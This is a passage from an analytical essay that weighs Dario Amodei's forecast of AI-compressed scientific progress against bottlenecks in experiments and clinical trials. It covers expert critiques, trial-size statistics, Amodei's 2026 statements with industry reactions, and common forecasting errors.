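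Amodei is also very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. Over ten years, that would be the same hundredfold average rate. His reason amounts to the R × L limit applied to a whole field: one year leaves time for almost no mistakes, while ten years leave time for several rounds of experiments, which a huge number of projects could go through in parallel.

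For drugs, he expects "a few tries" at about a year each, well within five to ten years. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. Approval is much quicker when a treatment works very well, and he cites the first mRNA vaccines for COVID, which took nine months. But if each try takes eight years, as in the estimates by Paul and colleagues, two tries take 16. The forecast for medicine therefore depends more on how long each try takes than on whether the AI is 10 or 100 times faster than a person. In the middle estimate for the drug above, the difference between 10 and 100 times changes the date by about five months.

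Some of Amodei's specific predictions don't follow from a compressed century. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year, and suggests that AI could cut deaths by 95 per cent or more. At that pace, the death rate would fall by 64 per cent in 50 years and 87 per cent in a century, and a 95 per cent cut would take 148 years. He also suggests that the human lifespan could double to 150 years, but says in a footnote that it may be impossible to tell within the decade whether it has.

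### Does he expect too little or too much?

Some readers thought the forecast too cautious. It describes AI that is somewhat smarter than the best humans and stays near that level, but these readers said the AIs might soon design much more capable successors, or build robots or molecular machines that run experiments many times faster. They also asked how anyone could be confident that there is no way round a bottleneck when the AIs would give it more thought than civilisation has ever given anything.

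Amodei partly anticipated this. He thinks AI will probably improve itself, but that the effect on science will be smaller than people imagine because the other limits will remain. That is plausible for the first few years, when experiments still have to use existing laboratories. It is less convincing towards the end of the decade, when the AIs could have built better laboratories.

McCarty looks for ways to speed up the experiments themselves. Researchers could breed faster-growing bacteria, copy genes without using living cells, or make synthetic DNA cheaper. The price of synthetic DNA fell 200-fold between 2000 and the mid-2020s but has not fallen since 2020. The most valuable advance would be a "virtual cell", a simulation good enough to replace many laboratory tests. But building one would first take a lot of laboratory work, because biologists often can't predict even whether a plant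 gene will work in a bacterium.

Automating that work may also be harder than it looks. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that an experiment kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. To catch the problem, a robot would have had to notice an oily film in the dish that nobody had told it to look for.

#### Better drugs and faster trials

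Teslo thinks Amodei underrates the limits. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, Amodei suggested that trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replies that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its length. Even when a drug is excellent, researchers have to recruit patients and follow them up, and regulators have to review the results.

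Osteoporosis is her main example. Tests in rats predict the effects of osteoporosis drugs unusually well, and about 84 per cent of Phase III trials succeed, compared with 58 per cent for all diseases. Yet a Phase III trial follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, because researchers must wait for enough of them to break a bone. Each trial costs between $500 million and $1 billion, and only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage development.

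The statistics of such trials show that each side is partly right. Let h be the fracture rate among patients on the new drug, divided by the rate in the comparison group. For two groups of equal size and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, a standard approximation is

number of fractures needed ≈ 31 ÷ (ln h)²

A trial of a drug that cuts fractures by a fifth (h = 0.8) needs to record about 630 fractures, while a trial of one that halves them (h = 0.5) needs about 65. So a much better drug can have a much shorter trial, as Amodei argues. But the comparison group usually gets the best existing treatment. If that treatment already prevents most fractures, even an excellent new drug may not halve the rest. A large benefit also doesn't make rare or delayed side effects appear sooner.

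Amodei's argument therefore works best for diseases with no good treatment and an outcome doctors can measure quickly, while Teslo's works best for slow diseases and ageing. She warns that investors will also favour quick trials, which would leave slow diseases even further behind.

She agrees that some waits could be shorter. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them, and people in the industry told her this was about twice as fast as in the United States. A reader argued on the site of her publisher, Asimov Press, that the slowness of today's trials isn't very relevant to a world in which AI compresses a century of science into a decade. That is fair if the AI has already changed how trials work, but the forecast has to explain those changes too.

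In *AI After Drug Development*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk, someone who works on AI for clinical trials says that companies rarely run out of interesting ideas for drugs, but that testing each one is enormously expensive. If so, a mind that has ideas a million times faster would mostly add to the ideas waiting to be tested, unless it could also tell which ones deserve a test.

### What Amodei has claimed since

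In January 2025 Amodei said it might be possible to double the human lifespan in five to ten years, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeated his definition of powerful AI but described its speed in two ways. He wrote that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than people, and that a country of such AIs could take ten cognitive actions for each of ours. A forecaster who copied a value of s from that sentence could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

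By the summer of 2026, Amodei was comparing the forecast with results. In July he said that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress a year, as IBTimes UK reported in *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. He blamed the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it, and the infrastructure around science. In August he said the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings*. He still expected early signs of progress in biology within months (Business Today, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*).

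On 10 November, Anthropic released a video for investors before its shares went on sale. In it, Amodei predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Kalinic reports that Dave Ricks, the head of Eli Lilly, thought this would be amazing but was unlikely, since most of biology is still unknown and randomised trials in people take the longest. Jeff Leiden of Vertex Pharmaceuticals dismissed such timelines, saying his company had tested about 50 AI companies on roughly 10,000 compounds and none had produced a working drug on its own. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the timeline impossible, as Constantin reported in *Can AI cure cancer?* (2026). Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, called the part about mental illness "absolute fantasy".

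Drug companies know the waits better than anyone, but the AI they have used falls well short of what Amodei's essay describes. The better objection is that his claim had changed. In the essay, he counted from the arrival of powerful AI and made an exception for rare cancers that would persist. In the video, he treated the period as already under way and made no such exception.

Under the worked forecast for a drug, a company facing nine years of waiting would have to start by late 2027 and succeed with its first candidate to win approval by the new deadline of November 2036. In the favourable case of 20 months, it could make five attempts in a row. The prediction therefore holds only if nearly every major disease gets something close to the favourable case. Nine days later, Amodei returned to more careful language. *La IA “te necesita”* (Expansión, 2026) reports that he said AI "could" compress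 a century of progress into a decade, and acknowledged that results were still preliminary and that trials take time.

### Common errors

The simplest mistake is to divide a project's whole duration by s. With a million-fold speedup, that would cut a 13.5-year drug project to seven minutes, while the middle estimate above is nine years.

People who know the waits well tend to make the opposite mistake of treating them as permanent. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and $700 in 2021, according to McCarty. Anyone who had planned the next 20 years of genetics around the 2001 price would have overestimated the 2021 cost by a factor of about 140,000. A forecaster should ask whether each wait comes from a law of nature, a machine, a budget or a rule, because these change at very different rates.

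Forecasters can also easily count speed and copies twice. A data centre's total token output already includes every copy it runs, so multiplying it by the number of copies would be wrong. Multiplying Amodei's tenfold rate of discovery by the number of copies would also be wrong, because that rate is his guess at the combined effect of all the AIs.

Finally, a speedup in one field may be a poor guide to the speedup in another. On Cheeky Pint, Amodei suggested that programming is an early indicator of what will happen everywhere else, only faster. This may be true of AI's ability to do the thinking. But a programmer can often run a test in a second, while a human cell takes about a day to divide, roughly 86,000 times as long.
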